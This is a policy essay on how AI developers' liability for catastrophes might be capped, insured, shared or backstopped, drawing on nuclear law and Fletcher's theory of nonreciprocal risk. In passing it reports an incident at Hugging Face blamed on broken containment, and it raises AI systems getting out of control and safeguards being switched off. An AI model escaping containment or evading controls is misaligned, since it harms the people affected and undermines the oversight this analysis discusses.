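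The companies that testified in 1956 said they would not build reactors without protection, but AI developers have already built their models and sold them around the world with no cap and little insurance. Supporters of a cap therefore can't argue that the industry would not exist without one. Allen is mainly concerned that businesses may hold back from using AI if they cannot insure against its mistakes. That is a reason to help those businesses get insurance, but a weak reason to limit developers' liability to strangers.

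### Trout's nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most direct adaptation of nuclear law. The proposal covers only what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for such an event, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the way the system failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

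Trout puts liability on developers because he thinks they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models come to act with less supervision. Like the drafters of the Paris Convention, he favours exclusive liability partly because it conserves insurers' capacity. That argument is less convincing for AI, because a reactor's operator controls the plant, while a developer may have sold its model to a business that switched off the safeguards. Under exclusive liability, that business would owe the victims nothing.

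The obvious objection to the cap is moral hazard. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, and that a cap does no harm if it is "well above the expected solvency of liable parties" and insurance is compulsory. He adds that raising the cap much beyond, for example, $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. The $200 billion figure is about twelve times the cap for a large American reactor.

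Both parts of this reply are harder to defend for the largest companies. In his later article on regulation by insurance, Trout estimates that the most liability cover any company can buy is about $20 billion. Payment of the other nine-tenths of a $200 billion liability would therefore depend on the developer's own assets. A start-up would run out of money long before it reached the cap. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and had market values above a trillion dollars in 2025. They might be able to pay well over $200 billion, in which case the cap would protect their shareholders from losses they would otherwise bear under bankruptcy law.

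Trout gives no measurements to support the claim about care. His later article also finds that developers spend too little on safety research, partly because their competitors share the benefits, so there may still be useful precautions to take. If a higher cap did lead developers to pursue fewer projects, that would not necessarily be a drawback. Some projects may not be worth their full risk, and a developer that has to pay for that risk has a reason to drop them.

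Trout expects any insurer willing to cover such disasters to charge more than 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, or over $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. The owner of an American nuclear site pays about 0.3 per cent. Trout argues that a law with low limits, many exclusions and a free choice of insurer would achieve little, because the richest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that have no reason to challenge them. He would bar that arrangement and require a few large developers to buy catastrophe cover with high limits, preferably from a single specialist insurer they jointly own.

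Critics doubt that anyone can price an AI catastrophe. Trout examined how insurers had handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear power and terrorism, and his findings partly support them. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they had thought about, even when data were scarce, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures during COVID-19 caught them unprepared. Trout replies that governments did not foresee those events either, and that insurers improve quickly once they have a danger in mind. This is a good argument for making insurers study AI disasters, but it gives less reason to trust the first premiums they set.

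Trout separately proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses too large for any private insurer. The government would charge each developer a premium based on the risk that developer creates, similar to the yearly fee that Congress could charge reactor owners for unlimited public cover. Some AI researchers believe that advanced systems could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Trout accepts that a premium for such a risk would really be a tax, and suggests spending the money on safety. The government would still have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Trout also warns that a badly designed federal backstop would "simply be a subsidy for AI companies".

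### Making developers pay for one another

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani develop the idea of a jointly owned insurer. Its members would put their own money at risk, enforce common standards, review one another's incidents and share safety research. The three authors think lawsuits alone would be too slow and would mostly end in settlements between lawyers, with no expert finding of what went wrong. All work for AIUC, which could gain from a larger insurance market.

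In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI to fire in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. But a fire mutual can spread the loss of one house over many members, while a frontier AI mutual might have only half a dozen. If six developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $3.3 billion, about 20 times the maximum a reactor owner can owe per reactor after one accident.

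The small membership may also help. Each developer would have a large stake in the others' conduct and could hardly ignore it, and an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. The nuclear industry's peer reviews are supposed to rely on the same shared interest. But when American utilities began those reviews, they mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by discussing their failings with one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and may be much less willing to open their laboratories to rivals.

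Benjamin Gil Friedman goes further in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, proposing "shared residual liability", under which all frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible developer could pay. He bases this on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. According to an article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), developers would then have a reason to share tools for keeping AI systems under control, since a safer competitor would reduce everyone's exposure.

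Under Price-Anderson, the owner of the failed reactor pays no more per reactor than other owners do. In Friedman's plan, the responsible developer would lose everything before anyone else paid, so it would have far more reason to be careful. Other developers could fairly object that they might have to pay enormous sums for a competitor they could not control. Friedman wants that risk to make developers watch one another, but a developer can act on what it sees only if it has some power over its competitors. A mutual insurer could provide that power by refusing to insure a member, if the law made insurance compulsory.

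### A federal backstop

Other proposals add public money on top. Staff of insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). According to Allen, the report sketches a scheme with about $500 million of private cover at the bottom and an industry fund in the low tens of billions above it. These amounts are close to those for large American reactors, though even the bottom layer is more than OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy. The report also lists special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds as possible tools for the worst risks. Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, recommend such bonds for risks that ordinary insurers cannot carry, and think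 the bonds could push developers toward tougher safety standards.

Allen supports this layered scheme and would put federal money above the industry's. He cites Price-Anderson as the precedent and describes the federal government as covering losses above the other two layers. That was true in the late 1970s, while retrospective premiums were gradually replacing the federal indemnity. For large reactors today, Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage above the cap. A scheme that guaranteed federal money for AI disasters would be more generous to victims than the current nuclear one and would leave taxpayers with the kind of risk that Congress spent decades moving to reactor owners.

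The other precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, pay the first losses themselves and share the rest with the government, which can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on premiums. The Act caps total payments at $100 billion a year. Allen reports that the coalition regards the Act as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has made insured businesses less careful. He replies that federal money would be safer if it covered only losses exceeding a large industry fund, because developers and insurers would lose their own money first.

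Allen also points out that an AI disaster may be harder to identify than a nuclear one. Regulators know where every reactor is, and a meltdown is easy to recognize. An AI failure might appear as thousands of separate losses in different industries, and somebody would have to decide whether they were one event. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. Allen would have Congress decide in advance which events qualify and which official will certify them.

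### No cap, and damages for near misses

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also favours compulsory insurance but would give developers no immunity in exchange. A developer would owe the full damage, and its insurer would pay up to the policy limit. Weil expects insurers to inspect carefully, charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, and require changes as a condition of cover, because they would lose money if they misjudged a developer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge whether a model is safe.

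Insurers have no claims record for frontier AI, but Weil points out that they also lacked one when they first covered satellites and reactors. He argues that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover. He also rejects the complaint that premiums might slow the industry, saying that the system is working if a developer cannot afford the premium for a dangerous practice.

Weil concedes that the largest disasters are a harder problem. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. As with nuclear insurance, premiums would hardly reflect the risk of damage far above the policy limit. He would make insurers disclose their assessments of these risks and hold them liable for false ones. He would also have courts impose punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a developer nearly caused a catastrophe.

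One way to calculate the award is to spread the part of the disaster that nobody could pay for over the near misses that come before it. Suppose a practice has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with losses *L*, of which the developer and its insurers could pay only *y*. If the same practice has a probability *q* of causing a near miss that reaches a court, the punitive damages for each near miss should be

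*p* × (*L* − *y*) ÷ *q*.

If the practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay $40 billion, the expected unpaid loss is $96 million. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, the developer should pay $9.6 billion for each near miss. The developer then has the same financial reason to give up the practice as if it could pay for the whole disaster.

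The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind. The direct harm seems to have been small, but he argues that the failures behind it, weak safeguards and broken containment, are the ones that would lead to a much worse event. Ordinary damages would have little effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

A court would find it very hard to estimate the numbers in this formula. Estimates of the probability of a reactor accident have varied enormously even after decades of study, and AI has a much shorter record. An estimate ten times as high would make the award ten times as large. American constitutional law also limits such awards. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards could lawfully reach ten times the victim's own damages. For a near miss that did $10 million of harm, this limit would usually keep the award below $100 million, about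 1 per cent of the amount in the example.

Besides these awards, Weil's plan relies on the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, which he argues would also prevent many of the uninsurable ones. He is also open to shared liability among developers and to a public backstop. The argument about precautions is plausible for hacking incidents but weaker for a danger that gives no warning through smaller accidents, because insurers and courts would have nothing to react to.

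### Who would pay for a $100 billion disaster

The table applies the main designs to a $100 billion disaster caused by a developer with $20 billion in assets. It assumes that the developer has $300 million of insurance today, that a compulsory policy would provide $20 billion, that the industry fund holds $25 billion, and that the federal layer has no limit.

| Design | Responsible developer and its insurers | Other developers or industry fund | Taxpayers | Victims |
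|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $20.3 billion | none | none | $79.7 billion |
| Trout's nuclear model, $200 billion cap | $40 billion | none | none | $60 billion |
| Weil's plan, no cap | $40 billion | none | none | $60 billion |
| Shared residual liability | $20.3 billion | $79.7 billion | none | none |
| Layered federal backstop | $0.5 billion | $25 billion | $74.5 billion | none |

Trout's plan and Weil's give the same result, although only one has a cap, because the developer runs out of money at $40 billion, far below the $200 billion cap. The payments under the two plans would differ only if the damage exceeded $200 billion and the developer could pay more than that. For most developers, compulsory insurance would help victims much more than unlimited liability would.

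Victims receive full payment only if other developers or taxpayers contribute. Trout's government insurance would have the same effect, with premiums covering some of the cost in advance. The layered backstop is easiest on the responsible developer, which would lose little beyond its insurance and its share of the industry fund. Under shared liability, the other developers would need almost $80 billion between them to pay victims in full, which is realistic if they include companies like Alphabet and Microsoft but not if they are mostly start-ups.

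### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurance, taxes on risk and near-miss awards all require an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes making this estimate by copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs as part of its terrorism insurance programme. The work could begin before anyone agrees on who should pay.

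Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers in the market must estimate their total losses and how much of them the government would cover. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud computing company with malicious software. The estimate for another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

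Critics may say that AI disasters are too varied and too global for this method, since one failure could set off others. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that many consequences, such as a disease outbreak or a failure of cloud services, would resemble events that insurers already study. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that businesses throughout the United States can now buy cover for it. They answer the worry that such scenarios would spread alarm by arguing that insurers would give the least plausible ones little weight.

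The exercise is cheap enough to be worth trying, but insurers would estimate only how much a given disaster would cost, and a premium also depends on how likely it is. For reactors, the probability of the worst accidents has always been at least as hard to estimate as the damage. The cost estimates could still help a legislature decide how large an insurance requirement or an industry fund should be.

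### Shields in exchange for certification

State legislators have shown more interest in protecting developers that meet safety standards than in capping damages. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers in return not be liable when customers misuse their models. The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom also paid for Allen's paper, which recommends it.

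Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that certified developers were not liable for the kinds of harm the certifier had checked. A victim could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the certifier, or hidden serious risks found later. California's SB 813 would also have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a milder version. From July 2027 the state may license up to five certifiers, and their approval will count as evidence in a company's favour without fully protecting it.

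A nuclear cap still leaves the owner liable for part of the damage, whereas a complete shield for an AI developer would amount to a cap of zero for the harms it covered. Ball's proposal would leave victims of misuse to sue the person who misused the model, who might have no money or never be found.

Weil objects mainly that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks could shop around for a rating agency that would approve their securities, and he expects AI developers to look for lenient certifiers in the same way. Allen replies that states would license the certifiers and could bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Weil answers that to detect lenient certification, a government would need much of the expertise it was trying to get from the certifiers. He is probably right that licensing alone will not solve the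 problem, since a certifier, unlike an insurer, loses no money directly when it approves a dangerous system.

### The dispute in Washington

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and prefers to rely on liability. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned developers to report incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm". It did not say what would happen to developers that failed to comply.

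A cap or a shield is harder to defend if lawsuits are meant to replace regulation, because any limit on lawsuits weakens the replacement. This approach also relies heavily on the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law could make developers more careful but should play a secondary role, and said they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law might be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do.

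The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. An earlier draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Weil thinks a short amendment could turn the auditors into insurers with their own money at stake.

The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is an early test of existing law, and a ruling on that allegation could help settle how careful developers must be. It would show much less about who pays for a catastrophe, because OpenAI could pay for the damage at Hugging Face by itself.

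## Whether a cap for AI developers would concede that their risk is nonreciprocal

A developer that asks for a liability cap seems to admit that its product could do more damage than it could pay for. One could argue that it also admits that its risk is nonreciprocal. If that argument were sound, asking for a cap would always give a reason to refuse it, because on Fletcher's theory the victims of a nonreciprocal risk have a right to full compensation, which a cap can deny them.

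### The argument in four steps

1. Developers want a cap because a single disaster could cost more than they and their insurers can pay. (This is a claim about size.)
2. Victims or taxpayers bear the loss above the cap. (This follows from what a cap is.)
3. Those people impose no comparable risk on developers. (This is a claim about reciprocity.)
4. Anyone who asks for a cap, or grants one, therefore acknowledges a nonreciprocal risk. (This is a conclusion about reciprocity.)

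A company that asks for a cap plainly accepts the claim about the size of its risk. It need not accept that victims impose no comparable risk, and the conclusion that its risk is nonreciprocal depends on that claim. Two shipping companies whose vessels use the same narrow channel might both want a cap, because either company's ship could sink the other's, along with cargo worth more than the company at fault could pay for. Each would still impose the same risk on the other.

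Fletcher's test requires a risk to be greater in degree as well as different in kind. If degree means average harm, a risk can be too large to insure and still be small in degree. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster in the United States. The average harm is $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American, while other people's driving costs the average American at least a few hundred dollars a year in injuries and damage. One could reasonably answer that severity matters more than the average when a disaster would ruin many people at once, but a company can ask for a cap without holding that view.

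### Caps in other industries

Shipowners had a cap long before nuclear operators did. In 1851 Congress limited what a shipowner owed, for accidents in which he was not personally at fault, to the value of the ship and its earnings from the voyage. Congress wanted to attract investment in American shipping, whose British competitors already had similar protection. The limit applies to collisions between ships, a clear case of reciprocal risk. One of Fletcher's examples is two sailors who tie their ships to the same buoy in rough weather. The limit also applies when the victims could never endanger a ship in the same way. After the container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 and killed six workers, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million, a small fraction of the cost of a new bridge.

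The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what an airline owed for a passenger killed or hurt on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. The industry was young, and governments feared that a single crash could bankrupt an airline. The risk is nonreciprocal because passengers pose hardly any danger to the airline, although they choose to take that risk. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced the older treaty for most flights, sets no maximum for death or injury, though above a certain amount an airline can escape liability by proving that it was not at fault. The risk was still nonreciprocal in 1999, but the industry could manage without the cap because airlines had grown richer and insurers more experienced.

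Fletcher's simplest example of a nonreciprocal risk is the risk that aircraft impose on people on the ground, and American law sets no general cap on what an airline owes those people. It requires at least $20 million of insurance per aircraft for harm to people other than passengers, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. When claims from the attacks of September 11, 2001, threatened to exceed the airlines' insurance, Congress capped the airlines' liability at the amount of that insurance and created a public fund that paid victims about $7 billion.

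Workers' compensation laws, which spread through the American states in the 1910s, limit what an employer owes an injured worker to medical costs and part of the lost wages. A factory owner's machines endanger the workers, who pose no similar danger to the owner, though they may endanger one another about equally. Workplace injuries are small and frequent, so insurers can cover them easily. Employers accepted liability without fault in exchange for predictable bills, and fear of an unpayable loss played little part in their decision. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a similar federal scheme for some AI harms, with fixed benefits and no right to sue under state law.

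Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986, after lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine had driven several of them out of the market. It moved most claims to a federal programme, which pays for injuries out of a tax on each dose and limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites vaccines as useful products that liability has probably forced off the market. The risk a manufacturer imposes on a vaccinated child is nonreciprocal, because the child poses no danger to the manufacturer. The relationship among families is more reciprocal, since each family that accepts the small risk of a side effect helps protect the others from infection.

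The survey of safety-critical industries describes two more arrangements that are hard to reconcile with the concession argument. A company that sells baggage scanners or other anti-terrorism equipment can have its liability capped at the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry, although the danger comes mostly from terrorists. A company that launches rockets has no cap, even though a rocket endangers the people beneath it far more than they endanger it. The company insures against the largest probable loss, up to $500 million for harm to outsiders. The government may pay roughly the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1988, and the company owes the rest.

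| Activity | Do victims impose a similar risk in return? | Main reason for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | other ships do, bridges and docks do not | to attract investment |
| International flights, 1929 | no | one crash could ruin a young airline |
| Factory work | fellow workers do, but not toward the owner | exchange for payment without proof of fault |
| Vaccines | no | to keep manufacturers in the market |
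| Anti-terrorism equipment | no, but the seller creates little of the risk | to encourage sales |
| Rocket launches | no | no cap |

Most of these victims impose no similar risk in return, but that lends the concession argument little support. Businesses generally endanger strangers more than strangers endanger them, whether or not their liability is capped. Blasting, fumigating and crop dusting are among Fletcher's standard examples of nonreciprocal risk, and the companies that do this work have no special cap. A cap is very weak evidence about reciprocity, though it is fairly good evidence that somebody feared losses that would be hard to insure, with workers' compensation as the main exception.

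### Lior's case for nonreciprocal AI risk

The claim that victims of AI impose no comparable risk therefore needs its own support. The legal scholar Anat Lior (2019) tries to provide it in *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, which combines Fletcher's test with the study of how things connect in networks. AI systems act faster than people, repeat the same action, and reach many platforms at once. Lior argues that so much activity creates excessive risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. She concludes that strict liability should apply, because liability for negligence depends on how carefully someone acted but not on how much they did.

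Lior also uses network theory to answer critics who think judges can only compare risks arbitrarily. In *The AI Accident Network*, Lior (2021) admits that Fletcher's test was heavily criticized when it appeared, but thinks a networked society gives it a new use. Counting connections helps to identify who could harm many people at once, but it doesn't measure the harm. A weather service may reach more people than a trading program while endangering far fewer of them.

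Some of Lior's own examples also involve reciprocal risks. High-frequency trading programs endanger one another about equally, and so do bots that attack each other's servers. If a trading program caused a crash, a rival firm with a similar program would be the victim of a reciprocal risk, but a pensioner who lost her savings would not. Whether a risk is reciprocal therefore depends on the victim as well as on the AI system.

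Some of Lior's arguments do not depend on reciprocity. In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, she argues that insurance could help small companies cope with strict liability. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she defends existing legal doctrines, including the rule that employers pay for harm their employees do at work. She thinks the people or companies that control an AI system should pay in the same way, because the system has no money of its own.

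### If nearly everybody uses AI

One reply to Lior is that AI is becoming something nearly everybody uses. If every household has AI agents that trade, write code and send messages, each household endangers the others, much as drivers do. The common-use test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts supports this reply, and Ramakrishnan expects the test to become a bigger obstacle to strict liability as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities. His main objection to strict liability, however, is that it would make developers pay for all the harm their models do, although much of the benefit goes to other people.

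Weil answers that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources. This seems right for now. A household that uses an AI model endangers other households, not the company that trained the model. The argument that near-universal use makes the risk reciprocal is therefore strongest for everyday accidents among users. It is much weaker for a disaster that begins inside a developer's own systems before the developer has sold anything, which Ramakrishnan counts among the serious risks. A cap would matter mainly for disasters, so near-universal use makes AI risk reciprocal mostly in cases where a cap would not be needed.

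Fletcher's theory allows for these differences because he judges reciprocity within groups of different sizes. Keeping a dog is a reciprocal risk in the community as a whole, while driving is a reciprocal risk only among drivers. Frontier developers could form a small group in which each endangers the others about equally. A developer harmed by a rival's model would then have to prove carelessness, but a member of the public would not. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) likewise opposes a single rule of strict liability for all AI, since an AI-enabled treadmill is less dangerous than a demolition robot. Henderson would leave potential catastrophes to specific legislation.

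### What the company, the legislature and the public acknowledge

Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is nonreciprocal for most of the people it would hurt, people can ask for a cap, grant one or accept one without acknowledging this.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would free frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is more generous than a cap, under which a company still pays up to the limit. Under the bill, a developer could owe more for injuring 99 people than 100. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass.

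An OpenAI spokesperson told PPC Land that such approaches focus on reducing the risk of serious harm while giving people and businesses access to the technology. The spokesperson thus acknowledged that serious harm is possible, without implying anything about whether the victims impose comparable risks in return. A company might want the protection because it expects to be blamed for its customers' crimes.

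Developers have also acknowledged the size of the danger without asking for anything in return. Weil points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A request for a cap would add little to that acknowledgment.

A legislature can grant a cap for reasons that have nothing to do with the victims, as Congress did for shipowners. The terms that accompany a cap are therefore better evidence of what the legislature believes about the risk. Trout's nuclear-style proposal combines a cap with strict liability. He defends strict liability partly by citing Lior's use of Fletcher, and says that an AI catastrophe would certainly show that the system had created a "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm". He defends the cap separately, arguing that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive.

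A legislature that adopted Trout's proposal for his reasons would acknowledge that the risk is nonreciprocal. The acknowledgment would come from imposing strict liability, and it would be just as clear without the cap. On Fletcher's theory, the legislature could then leave losses above the cap with taxpayers but not with victims. A statute that only removed liability would contain no such acknowledgment.

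The public's acceptance of a cap is the weakest evidence of all. People may accept one because they like the product, trust the company, or don't know the cap exists. As with reactors, a vote does little to show that the people who would lose have agreed. Acceptance also would not make the risk reciprocal. A passenger who agrees to fly still doesn't endanger the airline, although his consent may weaken his complaint if the airline compensates him too little.

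### What refusing a cap shows

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Its opposition does not imply that it considers its own risks small or reciprocal. A company that rejects such protection also gives up less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what it can pay.

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how much difference this can make. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the average damages, assuming strict liability and no insurance.

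| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for everyone combined, but the developer saves money by stopping at the basic one. A legal cap of $5 billion would produce the same figures, so refusing that cap would change nothing for this developer, though it would matter a great deal for a company with $500 billion.

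Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law gives such a company a better incentive, because it can escape liability by taking enough care. On these figures, that incentive works only if the required care isn't too expensive. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million for it rather than face an average cost of $60 million with the basic one. If they required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk losing a lawsuit.

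A government that refuses a cap may believe that the risk is nonreciprocal and that developers should pay in full, but it may also think the danger is small or have never considered the matter. Nor does limiting what victims can collect imply that a risk is nonreciprocal. Ordinary company law already limits it, because shareholders do not normally pay the debts of a bankrupt company. This rule protects the owners of a company with one truck even when the truck collides with another truck, although truck operators impose that risk on each other.

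Some developers have asked for more reliance on liability, not less. In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that it preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes after they happen rather than enforce rules beforehand. Weil replied that the threat of damages cannot deter a company from causing harm far beyond what it could pay. A developer that welcomes unlimited liability may be sincere and still expose most of its potential victims to losses it could not pay for.

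### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The nuclear cap covers a recognisable kind of accident at a known place, but legislators have not agreed on what counts as an AI catastrophe. SB 3444 would apply to incidents that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. A rival Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, SB 3261, would set up a reporting system for incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 people, according to Fortune.

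A definition based on what a model can do would be no easier to apply. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, and one that can find flaws only in simple software. The danger falls gradually from one to the next, and he sees no obvious place to draw a line.

A court could count the people who lived within 50 miles of Duke Power's reactors and consider what they received in exchange for the cap. Nobody can do this for an AI model, because it has no site and therefore no neighbours. This uncertainty helps defenders of a cap in one way, since voters who cannot tell whether they will be among the victims have more reason to choose fair terms.

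But many of the victims might live in countries where nobody voted on the cap. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but even with a single victim, it was hard to settle which country's courts and laws should apply. If Congress capped developers' liability, a foreign court might still award full damages, though Weil warns that victims could have trouble collecting from a developer with few assets in their country. The nuclear conventions settle such questions for their members, but no equivalent treaty covers AI. People in countries without frontier developers also have an especially strong claim that the risk is nonreciprocal, much like people in the countries without reactors that the revised Paris Convention protects.

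AI users also differ from a power company's customers, who benefit from the reactor but cannot make it more dangerous. Someone who uses an AI model can remove its safeguards or give it a harmful task. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. The company benefits from the model and may suffer from its defects, but it also exposes its own customers to bad medical advice, so it would have a weaker complaint about a cap than they would.

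Weil has another objection to copying the Price-Anderson Act. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so a nuclear cap can serve mainly to organise compensation. Nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make the most powerful AI models safe, so he wants liability to give developers a reason to be careful. A cap would weaken that incentive when regulators had little to put in its place. Tran doubts that governments could easily justify paying for damages above the cap, because AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does.

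### Disasters that leave nobody to pay or to claim

Every nuclear compensation scheme assumes that victims will survive to make claims, that courts will hear them and that someone will be able to pay. Chernobyl and Fukushima both left governments in place that could have compensated everyone. Weil considers AI disasters after which this would not be possible. If one killed a million people, damages of $5 million per death would total $5 trillion, far more than any developer and its insurers could pay. A worse disaster might destroy the legal system, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim.

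A cap makes no difference to losses that nobody could have paid, so asking for one concedes nothing about them. Such losses are a more serious problem for Fletcher's theory, which permits unequal risks only if victims are compensated. If nobody can pay the damages or collect them, neither limited nor unlimited liability can make the risk fair to the victims, and a society would have to decide whether to allow the activity at all.

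Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to make developers pay before such a disaster happens. He points out that how large a disaster these damages can account for depends on how many near misses there are. If insurance could cover at most $20 billion and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they could account for a disaster of up to $20 trillion. With only ten near misses, they could account for no more than $200 billion, a small part of the damages for a million deaths. If near misses are that rare, Weil says, governments may need to approve AI models in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
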